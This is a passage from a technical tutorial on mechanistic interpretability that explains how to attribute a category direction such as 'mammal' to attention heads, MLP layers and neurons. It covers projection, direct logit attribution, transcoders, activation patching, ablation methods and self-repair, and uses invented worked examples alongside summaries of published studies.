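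The error in a component's share is roughly the amount of the unwanted direction in $v'$ times what the component writes along it, so components with large outputs are the most likely to be ranked too high. A good check is to reverse the unwanted property. If the researcher compares "whale" with "budgie" and the components write the same amounts, except that the "pet" differences are reversed, the head's share falls from 1.8 to −1.0, while MLP0's stays at 1.5. The researcher can also repeat the calculation with directions estimated from different sets of families, and trust only the part of the ranking that stays the same.

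### Using an output word as the direction

In direct logit attribution, the direction is the unembedding vector of an output word, such as "mammal" after "A dog is a kind of". With the scale fixed, the word's logit splits into one contribution per component, as the projection does. This direction comes from the model's weights, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

Measuring along the difference between two directions matters here too. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studied a one-layer, two-head model whose task was to choose between two names, one of which appears twice in the prompt. One head mostly writes the sum of the directions for the correct and incorrect names, and the other mostly writes the correct direction minus the incorrect one. When the model adds these outputs, the incorrect name roughly cancels. Both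 heads appear to do the same thing along the correct name's direction alone, so only the difference between the two directions shows which head distinguishes the names. The separation isn't perfect, because the second head also writes a little along the sum.

The method works well for questions about the model's next word. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied it to a model that places digits in a grid. Some heads lower the logits of digits already in their column and raise those of absent digits. The researchers checked this by replacing the heads' outputs with averages.

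Direct logit attribution is much less suitable for finding "mammal" at the token "dog", where the vector can contain the category without making the word "mammal" a likely next token. If the "mammal" direction at layer 10 has a cosine of 0.1 with the unembedding vector of "mammal", then MLP0's 1.9 units along the category direction add only 0.19 units along the word's direction. Direct logit attribution would rank MLP0 near the bottom, even though MLP0 added more of the category than any other component.

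At the end of "A dog is a kind of", the method has a different limitation. It measures only what components add at "of", so it counts a late head that brings "mammal" over from "dog" but not the MLP layers that wrote it there. Measuring those layers' total effect, which includes their influence through other components, requires ablation or patching. The method can also attribute an effect to a component that doesn't have it, for example when later heads erase what the component wrote, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) showed in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

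We can also find which words a head promotes without choosing any in advance. *Head Pursuit* (2025) collects a head's outputs on many inputs and looks for a small set of unembedding vectors that together reproduce them. It tested heads of Mistral 7B this way on trivia questions. A later account, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), mentions heads for colours, numbers and sentiment. If the words for these vectors were "dog", "whale" and "horse", the head would be a good candidate for a "mammal" head. But the method describes heads only in terms of output words, so it may miss a category that the model isn't about to output.

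### Scoring heads by their cosine with a concept

The best-known method for linking heads to an arbitrary concept vector is attention module discovery, which Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) introduced in *From Concepts to Components*. They call it concept-agnostic because it works the same way for any concept vector, such as a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder's decoder column or an unembedding vector. Each head's score is its average cosine with the concept vector $v_c$ over a set $D$ of prompts about the concept:

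$$\text{score}(l,h)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\cos\big(\text{head}^{\,l,h}(p),\,v_c\big)$$

The highest-scoring heads form the module. To test it, Su and colleagues multiplied the outputs of those heads by a number $s$. With $s=-1$, each head adds the negative of its usual output to the residual stream.

They tried this on four concepts in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. They used autoencoder features as the concept vectors and around 100 prompts per concept. For each concept, five heads stood out. When asked which animal barks, the model normally answers the dog. With the five "dog" heads reversed, it named the hummingbird and added that butterflies can bark too.

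That one answer can't show what the heads contribute. A model that had lost "dog" might have named the wolf or the seal. Naming a hummingbird would also fit a loss of "mammal", or more general damage. This is a real concern, since reversing the "San Francisco" heads led the model to list New York and London among the cities of California.

The results for "French" are stronger because Su and colleagues could count how many answers were in French. All five heads were in layer 16 or above, out of 26 layers. On 3,188 questions in French, reversing these heads cut the share of answers in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the autoencoder feature itself cut it to 3.98% at best.

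A "reasoning" module improved scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma 7B. These gains are small, especially given that Su and colleagues chose the multiplier with a grid search and took the concept vector from 100 of the test questions (without their answers). They also applied the method to an image classifier, where reversing three heads could reduce accuracy on a chosen label to 0%. Accuracy on other labels mostly stayed the same, though the model may have become worse at recognising things similar to the target.

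The method has two weaknesses as a way of finding what wrote "mammal" at "dog". It covers only heads, so the module can't include the MLP layers, which account for 2.9 of the 3.6 units in the invented example. It also uses only prompts about the concept, so a head that writes the same vector at every noun could score highly.

Using the cosine is the most serious problem, because it ignores how much a head writes. A head that adds 0.1 units along the direction and nothing else has a cosine of 1. A head that adds 3 units along it and 4 units perpendicular to it has a cosine of 0.6, although it contributes 30 times as much. Size matters in real models, where Katz and Belinkov found that only the few heads with the largest outputs shared many top words with the output of their attention layer. The cosine is still useful for finding specialised heads, but measuring how much each head contributes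 requires the projection onto the direction.

### Matching features across layers

With sparse autoencoders, one can look for the source of a category without running the model. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, start from a feature in the stream after a layer and look for its closest match in the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. In each place, the match is the feature whose decoder column has the highest cosine similarity with that of the starting feature. The three cosines suggest where the feature came from.

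| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the earlier stream |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by this layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

For example, a "mammal" feature after layer 3 might have a highest cosine similarity of 0.2 with the stream before the layer, 0.1 with the attention output and 0.9 with the MLP output. That would suggest the layer 3 MLP added it. The cutoffs for high and low similarity depend on the layer.

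Laptev and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with four datasets, ranging from children's stories to Python code. The cosines largely agreed with which matched features were active at the same time. The origin of many features was unclear in layers 0 to 5. Layers 6 to 15 were fairly steady, and from layer 16 on, more and more features came from the earlier stream. Fewer features came from an MLP alone after layer 18. Attention was rarely the source in any layer, possibly because of how they trained their attention autoencoders, but Llama showed a somewhat similar pattern.

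They also removed the matched feature from the model's vectors and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. When a feature had several active sources, removing one weakened the feature less. These tests covered only single-layer steps, at layers 6, 12 and 18.

A match shows that two directions are similar, but not how much one contributed to the other on a given word. "New in this layer" could also mean that the autoencoder for the earlier stream failed to learn the feature, which can happen because of feature splitting and absorption. In the example, the researcher should also project MLP3's output at "dog", "whale" and "sparrow" onto the decoder column. If MLP3 wrote the feature, the projection should be clearly higher for "dog" and "whale" than for "sparrow".

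Autoencoders trained separately for each layer may divide the stream into features differently. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, address this by training the features at each layer to predict those at the next. In eight models, features in neighbouring layers corresponded better than with comparable methods. This is partly expected because the training rewards features that predict the next layer's, so their ablation tests matter more than the correspondence.

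### Down to single neurons

A layer is a large unit, and a researcher who finds that MLP0 adds 1.6 units will want to know how. Since each neuron $n$ adds a fixed vector $w_n$ scaled by its activation $a_n$, the layer's share splits again:

$$v\cdot\text{mlp}=\sum_n a_n\,(v\cdot w_n)+v\cdot b$$

The factor $v\cdot w_n$ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once for every neuron in the model. If ten neurons supply 1.5 of MLP0's 1.6 units, the researcher can look at what activates each of them. If thousands of neurons each supply a little, studying single neurons won't explain much.

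Until recently, most researchers expected the second outcome, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. That was a main reason for using sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the coordinates of the MLP's output as the "neurons". Those are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. The activations $a_n$ are special because the network applies its non-linear function to each of them separately.

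They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They scored each unit by how much its change between a singular and a plural subject would affect the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the rest with averages. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better scoring method, which treats the attention weights, normalisation scales and gates as fixed, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. That circuit was about as compact as circuits made of autoencoder features.

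Agreement is a narrow grammatical task with simple templates, so results on it are weak evidence about categories. In a second test, which is closer to categories, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. When they scaled the activations of one group at a time, the model's top answer changed for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

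Getting from "Dallas" to "Texas" resembles getting from "dog" to "mammal", so neurons are probably of some use for categories too. But the 23 neurons were hand-picked from a much larger set, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily. For "mammal", it makes sense to start with neurons because they need no extra training and their contributions add up exactly to the layer's output. If the layer's share of the category direction turns out to be spread over thousands of neurons, a learned set of features is worth training.

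### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is one such learned set. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this to trace features back to their causes. At a single token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is

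$$z_i\,\big(f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}}\cdot f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $f^{\,i}_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it writes and $f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}$ is the vector the later feature reads with. Only $z_i$ depends on the input. Replacing $f^{\,j}_{\text{enc}}$ with $v$ gives the feature's share of the category projection.

Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were pieces of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski". A feature that writes "mammal" should have "dog", "whale" and "bat" near the top of its list, which would be good evidence that it recognises the words themselves. In a blind comparison on Pythia 410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared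 with 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so transcoder features seem to be no less interpretable.

Attribution graphs extend this to a whole prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with transcoder features and drew an edge for each direct effect of one feature on another. They held the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed so the inputs to each feature add up exactly. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and they are left unexplained because they have no inputs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs for open-weight models.

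A graph can end at an intermediate feature as well as at a logit, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* traced both in GPT-2 small. For "mammal", one could use the projection onto the category direction at "dog" as the end point and follow the edges back to the embedding. Such a graph would include routes through several layers, which the simple accounts leave out. It could show, for instance, that MLP2 writes "mammal" because it reads something that MLP0 wrote.

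Because the graphs hold attention weights fixed, they show what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues also used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature that reads from the stream at one layer can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. This makes the graphs simpler, but if MLP2 and MLP3 both add "mammal", the graph may show a single feature that reads at layer 2. A separate transcoder for each layer, or the model's own neurons, would be better for finding which layer wrote the category. Ameisen and colleagues mention both as workable alternatives.

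The replacement also only approximates the original model. In an 18-layer model, the version built from the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. Adding the error nodes restores the original outputs exactly for the prompt under study, but the two versions may respond differently when someone changes a feature. A share in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention on that model confirms it.

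## Telling components that compute the category from those that copy it

In the previous section's invented example, MLP3 adds 0.9 units more along the "mammal" direction at "dog" than at "sparrow". MLP3 may have computed the category from the word "dog", or it may only have amplified what MLP0 and MLP2 had already written. Attention heads are similarly ambiguous, because a head at "of" can write a lot of "mammal" just by copying it from "dog".

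A component computes the category if its output depends on other information in its input, such as the identity of the word. It copies the category if its output depends on the category already being in that input, so a component that amplifies the category counts as copying it.

### Comparing what a component reads with what it writes

The first step is to project the component's input onto the category direction $v$ as well as its output. The second is to patch the input. At "dog", the researcher replaces the input's projection with the one from "sparrow" and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

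$$x'_{\text{dog}}=x_{\text{dog}}+\big(v\cdot x_{\text{sparrow}}-v\cdot x_{\text{dog}}\big)\,v$$

The patched vector still identifies the word as "dog", but contains only as much "mammal" as "sparrow" does. The patch applies only to the copy of the stream that enters this one component, so nothing else in the network changes beforehand. Here are invented results for the MLP layers from the previous section, all given as differences between "dog" and "sparrow":

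| Component | In the input | Written | Written after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| MLP2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| MLP3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| MLP9 | 4.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

MLP0 computes the category, MLP3 amplifies it, and MLP2 does some of both. MLP9 erases the category only when it is present in the input. The first two columns alone can't distinguish computing from amplifying, since MLP0 could have turned 0.3 into 1.6 by amplifying it about fivefold.

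As a check, the opposite patch replaces the projection in MLP3's input at "sparrow" with the one from "dog". If MLP3 then writes about 0.8 at "sparrow", the "mammal" direction is enough to produce that output without any other information about dogs.

This test can make a component that copies the category look like one that computes it. A component may read "mammal" along one direction and write it along another, and a patch along $v$ then removes only part of what the component reads. It's therefore better to estimate a direction from the component's own input, and to repeat the test with several directions. A "dog" vector without its "mammal" part may also be unlike anything the model normally produces, so the researcher should compare the result with the effects of shifts of the same size in random directions.

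### What a head can do

With the attention weights fixed, the amount a head writes along $v$ is a weighted sum of the linear readouts $x_j\cdot r$ at the positions it attends to, where $r=W_{OV}\,v$. The head can then move "mammal" from "dog" to "of", strengthen it or write it along a new direction, but it can't compute a non-linear function of the "dog" vector.

Two things complicate this. First, the attention weights can depend on the category. If a head attends to the noun only when the noun names a mammal, and otherwise to the start of the text, its output distinguishes mammals even if it reads nothing else about them. Repeating the measurement with the attention weights frozen would reveal this. Second, $r$ can work as a lookup table, because it may be a sum of parts specific to "dog", "whale" and "bat", like the weights of the memorising probe in the section on choosing words. The head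 would then write "mammal" from the identity of the word. One can check for this by patching the category part of the source vector, as for an MLP layer.

### "Dog", "blue whale" and "sea horse"

"Dog" is usually one token, so its embedding identifies the word, and the embedding and MLP0 can supply the category without information from other positions. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer both read the layer's input, so MLP0 receives only the embedding. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that one could replace this MLP with a second embedding table without changing the model's outputs. A researcher could therefore project MLP0's output for every token in the vocabulary onto the "mammal" direction without running the model on any sentences. In GPT-2, MLP0 also reads the output of the attention heads in layer 0, so the preceding words can affect it.

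"Blue whale" has at least two tokens. No component at "whale" can represent the blue whale in particular until an attention head has brought "blue" over from the previous position. A component there can represent "mammal" before then, because "whale" alone indicates it. "Pangolin" is a harder case if the tokeniser splits it into pieces that mean nothing by themselves. "Sea horse" is harder still, since "horse" indicates the wrong category.

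A small calculation can show whether the model has combined two words or merely added them up. Take these invented projections onto the "mammal" direction at the second word:

| | "horse" | "trout" |
|---|---|---|
| "sea" | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "wild" | 4.2 | 0.4 |

If each word simply contributed its own amount, "sea" would lower both columns equally. Instead, it lowers "trout" by 0.1 and "horse" by 3.6. The difference between those changes,

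$$0.6-4.2-0.3+0.4=-3.5,$$

can only come from an interaction between "sea" and "horse". The component where this number first departs from zero is a candidate for having computed something new about the pair.

### Early MLPs and later heads

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models recall facts in two stages. In the first, called subject enrichment, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. In the second, called attribute extraction, later attention heads at the end of the prompt pick out the requested fact. The experiments used the 48-layer version of GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), with about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

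Enrichment was measured by multiplying the subject's vector by the unembedding matrix, taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counting how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share reached almost 50% in the later layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

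This is good evidence that enrichment needs the early MLP layers, but weaker evidence that those layers wrote the facts, because zeroing ten layers also changes the input to every later layer. The measure also counts only the output words the vector promotes. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that these just approximate the vector's contents, especially in early layers.

To measure extraction, they checked whether the word an attention layer promoted most at the last token was the model's answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. They then patched the input to the attention heads from some layer onwards, replacing the subject's current vectors with those from an early layer. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%, while patching the other positions had a weaker effect. The heads therefore rely on what the intervening layers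 add at the subject. But the patch replaced whole vectors, so it doesn't show what information was missing.

It is harder to tell whether the heads merely copy. When an attention layer ranked the answer first, the subject's vector ranked it only about 1,000th on average. Geva and colleagues conclude that the heads do more than pass the answer on unchanged. That is right, but a head could produce the same result by reading the answer along one direction and writing it along the direction of the output word. Their evidence from the weights is stronger. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's weights associated most strongly with one of the subject's tokens. Some heads may therefore do part of the lookup themselves.

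### How Pythia recalls an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at one kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. They gave Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, prompts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one example about golf, then a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Athletes suited their purpose because a first or last name alone, such as "Michael" or "Jordan", usually isn't enough to identify the sport.

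The team at Google DeepMind worked backwards from the answer. They replaced each component's output at the last token of the prompt with its output for an athlete in another sport, changing only its direct effect on the logits. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, and they mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16.

The next five heads are an example of copying. Head 20 usually attends to its own position at the last name token, and much of the five heads' effect came from copying what it wrote there to the end of the prompt. A table of contributions would list the five as separate sources of the sport, although they largely passed on head 20's output.

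To find where the sport first appears, the team built a probe without any training by multiplying head 20's weights by the unembedding vectors of the three sports. The probe identified the sport for 98% of the athletes at layer 16. It was already about 90% accurate by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8.

Yet patching had shown that MLPs 8, 11 and 13 contributed strongly to what head 20 reads. The team explains this by suggesting that these layers amplify a sport that earlier layers have already looked up. The same comparison is easy to make for "mammal". If the projection keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off, the later layers are probably amplifying the category. They could still be computing it afresh, because that can't raise accuracy either once nearly every word is classified correctly. Only patching the layer's input can distinguish the two.

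Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with averages made little difference to the early part of the process, while ablating the attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. The sport was still readable when the input was only the name, so the rest of the prompt hardly mattered. With both simplifications, accuracy was 85% after layer 6 and reached 94% with more layers included.

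In the resulting account, heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name at its last token, MLPs 2 to 6 look up the sport there, and later heads extract it. For two-token names, the vector entering MLP2 is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

MLP1 is missing from this account because ablating it reduced accuracy only from 85% to 81% after layer 6. It still seemed to affect whether the later heads attended to the name, perhaps by marking it as an athlete's, so a component can matter for the answer without writing the attribute.

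### The failure to find steps inside the MLPs

The study mostly failed to explain how MLPs 2 to 6 perform the lookup. The researchers at Google DeepMind tested two explanations.

In the first, single neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and directly write everything the model knows about that person. The evidence was clearly against this:

- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, so the layers build on one another.
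- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for eight others.
- The neurons that wrote the sport did little of the combining themselves. The team applied the calculation from the "sea horse" example to each neuron before and after its activation function. Typically only about 23% of the interaction between the two names arose in the neurons that wrote directly to head 20's input. Earlier neurons had computed the rest.

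In the second explanation, the first layers scramble each name into a vector unlike any other name's, and later layers look up the result. If the first layers only scrambled names, a probe couldn't read the sport at first, but the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs also wrote larger vectors for known names than for unknown ones, which scrambling wouldn't require. On the other hand, their outputs for full names were far from a sum of two parts. On a scale where 100% means no additive structure, most layers scored 60–70%, compared with 20–40% for MLPs with shuffled weights. A partial version of this explanation may be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

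A single neuron can both copy a category and help compute it. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so it partly amplifies a "baseball" direction that is already present. After the team removed that direction and two related ones from the input weights, the remaining weights still gave a randomly chosen baseball player a higher score than another athlete 83% of the time, down from about 89%. The neuron therefore also uses other information, though that could include "baseball" along directions the team didn't remove.

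Nanda and colleagues argue that one shouldn't expect readable steps in a task like recalling an athlete's sport. Knowing George Brett's sport doesn't help the network work out Tim Duncan's, so it has to memorise each case, and nothing in training favours a tidy method. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying its output. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" but still rated the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

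### How several partial answers add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (*Summing Up The Facts*, 2023) found that extraction at the end of the prompt is less selective than the two-stage account suggests. Working mainly with Pythia 2.8B, they split each head's direct contribution to the answer into the part from the subject tokens and the part from the relation tokens, such as "is in the country of". They called a head a subject head or a relation head if that group of tokens contributed, on average, more than ten times as much as the other.

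Subject heads write facts about the subject, even when the prompt is about something else. One noticeably promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads write many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, and the subject has almost no effect on their output. Mixed heads do both. MLP layers at the last token also promote many answers of the right kind, but don't favour the correct one.

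The correct answer wins because it is the one that all these writes have in common. Something similar could happen after "A dog is a kind of", with these invented contributions to three logits:

| Word | From a subject head | From a relation head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| bone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The relation head adds as much to "mammal" as the subject head does, but it has no information about dogs and would write the same output after "A sparrow is a kind of". Comparing its outputs on the dog and sparrow prompts reveals this, because the difference is zero. The subject head might also write "mammal" after "A dog is often kept in a", so its output isn't evidence that the model is answering a question about categories.

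Splitting a head's output by source token can mislead, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge, because earlier heads may already have moved information about the subject to the relation's tokens. If a head in layer 8 moves "mammal" from "dog" to "kind" and a later head reads it there, the split attributes it to the relation rather than the subject.

### Heads that write the kind of answer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated the outputs of heads in 13 newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families into vocabulary words. They found that some heads, which they call lexical task heads, promote words that describe the request. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the answer should be a country's capital and "companies" when it should be a product's maker. Other heads,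 which they call retrieval heads, promote the answer itself.

The definition is lenient, since a head qualifies if its top ten words include one match in at least 10% of the prompts of one style. Still, on average, 73% of the heads found for a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

The interventions are more convincing. Yang and colleagues averaged the task heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled them up and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. In prompts that the model had got wrong, strengthening the task heads also led more retrieval heads to promote the right answer. A retrieval head's output thus depends on both the request and the source vector, so a patching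 study should vary both.

Heads that write only the kind of answer requested could easily mislead a study of categories. In a question about capitals, the kind of answer ("city") is quite different from the answer ("Tokyo"). But "The class of animal that a dog belongs to is" contains "animal", whose direction probably overlaps heavily with that of "mammal", so the output of such a head would have a large projection onto the "mammal" direction. Replacing "dog" with "trout" would identify the head, because its output should stay the same.

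### From sports to mammals

The 17 tasks of Yang and colleagues include matching people to sports but no taxonomic relation, and the athlete study covers only names. The same tests can be applied to "mammal" without change. The lookup probably also happens early and at the subject's own position for "mammal", which fits Bogdan's finding that features of everyday objects are most readable in early layers. Later heads plausibly extract the category in prompts like "A dog is a kind of".

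The analogy with athletes is weakest in its claim that the lookup has no readable steps, because mammals have much in common, while an athlete's sport is close to arbitrary. The embedding of "otter" probably resembles those of other mammals because the words appear in similar texts, so an MLP layer could treat them alike without memorising each one. It might also compute "has fur" first and use that to write "mammal". Categories can also overlap. A dog can be a mammal, an animal and a pet, whereas each athlete in the data has only one sport, so it is harder to tell which category a component copied.

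*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026), which reports no experiments, separates contingent associations, such as Michael Jordan and basketball, from conceptual ones, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried". "Dog" and "mammal" don't fit neatly into either group, since biologists had to discover what mammals share, but a dog is necessarily a mammal. Beckmann argues that a network can store both kinds of association in the same way, as weights that turn one feature into another. If so, a network could store the link from "dog" to "mammal" in the same way as the link from Jordan to basketball.

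Beckmann also distinguishes recall, where one feature such as "dog" triggers "mammal", from combination, where several features such as "fur" and "milk" produce it together. The proposed measure divides the largest absolute weight into the output feature by the sum of all the absolute weights into it. A value near 1 would indicate recall. The measure gives the wrong answer for categories. If 100 animal features each connect to "mammal" with the same weight, the ratio is 0.01, which suggests combination, although any one of them is enough to trigger the category. Multiplying each weight by its feature's activation on the current word before taking the ratio would fix this. At "dog", one feature would then account for nearly all of what the layer writes to "mammal" if the layer recalls the category, and several would share it if the layer works the category out from an animal's traits.

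## Testing heads and MLPs by ablation and patching

Ablation and patching can show what the network would do without a component. This can't be read from a table of contributions, because later components may write more or less once an earlier output has changed.

### What to put in place of the output

| Ablation | The output at "dog" becomes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | also takes away anything the component writes at every word |
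| Mean | its average over a set of inputs | the average may be unlike its output for any real word |
| Resample | its output for another input, such as "sparrow" | brings in information about the other input |
| Optimal | the fixed vector that gives the lowest average loss | needs training, and depends on the task that defines the loss |

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024. It replaces a component's output with the fixed vector that reduces performance on the chosen task the least. Because the vector is the same for every input, it contains no information about the word. The remaining drop in performance is therefore a fair estimate of how much the model relies on the component's information.

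Zero ablation and mean ablation differ most for components whose output is the same everywhere. Suppose a head adds one constant vector at every noun, and later layers depend on it. Zeroing the head damages the model's answers about dogs, but mean ablation changes nothing. Mean ablation is the better test for a study of "mammal", since this head doesn't distinguish mammals from anything else.

Resampling can do a lot of damage if the other input is unsuitable. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced a random half of the numbers that Mistral 7B's heads compute before their output matrices. The model normally predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50% when the replacements were averages, 48% when they were zeros, and between 18% and 27% when they were values from random or machine-written text. Values from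 "A sparrow" would probably do much less damage when inserted into the run on "A dog", because the inputs are so similar.

The methods also remove different amounts of the category. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement value $v$ on a common scale:

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values for two contrasting inputs, and $\Delta$ is its value for the other input minus its value for the original input. In the invented example from the previous sections, MLP0 writes 1.9 units of "mammal" at "dog" and 0.3 at "sparrow", so with "dog" as the original input, $m$ = 1.1 and $\Delta$ = −1.6.

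| MLP0's 1.9 units at "dog" replaced with | Value | Dose $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1.9 | 1 |
| Average over equal numbers of mammals and other animals | 1.1 | 0 |
| Average over all nouns | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Value at "sparrow" | 0.3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.4 |

Zero ablation overshoots the value for "sparrow", and the effect of mean ablation depends on which nouns went into the average. When Ahmad and colleagues ablated single neurons, they found that both methods gave a different dose for every pair of prompts. Resampling from a chosen word gives more control. As with whole-vector patching, the comparison should include another mammal, such as "horse", which should leave the dose close to 1.

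### Direct and total effects

Suppose a researcher replaces MLP0's output with the same average at both "dog" and "sparrow". These are the differences between the two words along the "mammal" direction, before and after:

| Component | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MLP0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| MLP2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| MLP3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| One attention head | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
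| MLP9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | 3.6 | 1.3 | −2.3 |

The direct effect of MLP0 is the 1.6 units it writes. The later MLP layers read its output, so without it they write 1.2 units less in total. The attention head restores 0.5. The total effect is therefore 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.3, and the difference between the words falls from 3.6 to 1.3.

A researcher can measure the direct effect alone by ablating MLP0 while holding every later component at its original output. This gives the same 1.6 as in the table of contributions. Unlike direct effects, total effects don't add up to 3.6. Ablating MLP3 by itself might remove 0.8 units, but MLP0's total effect of 2.3 already includes the loss of most of what MLP3 writes.

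Ablating a component also removes information other than the category. In the previous section, MLP2 still wrote 0.7 units when only the "mammal" part of its input was patched. Ablating MLP0 reduces this to 0.3, because MLP0 also supplied other information about the word "dog". A large total effect therefore doesn't show that "mammal" was the important part of the component's output.

### The two directions of patching

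A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while the rest of the network processes a different input. Patching can test both, using one run on "A dog is a kind of" and another on "A trout is a kind of":

- Noising puts the component's "trout" output into the "dog" run. If the model stops preferring "mammal", the component was necessary.
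- Denoising puts the "dog" output into the "trout" run. If the model starts preferring "mammal", the component was sufficient.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. If two heads both copy "mammal" to the end of the sentence and the model needs only one of them, noising either head alone has no effect, so both look irrelevant, but denoising either one changes the answer to "mammal". If the model needs both heads, noising either one makes the answer wrong, and denoising either one alone has no effect. A study that patches in only one direction will miss the heads in one of these cases.

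MLP0 is likely to pass both tests whatever the category, since patching the earliest layers mostly swaps the word.

### Self-repair

The head's increase from 0.4 to 0.9 units in the example is a case of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for an ablated one. If the head had kept its original output, the ablation would have caused a drop of roughly 2.8 units instead of 2.3. With enough self-repair, ablating an important component has no visible effect.

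McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this the Hydra effect. In Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, ablating one attention layer led later attention layers to contribute more to the answer. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

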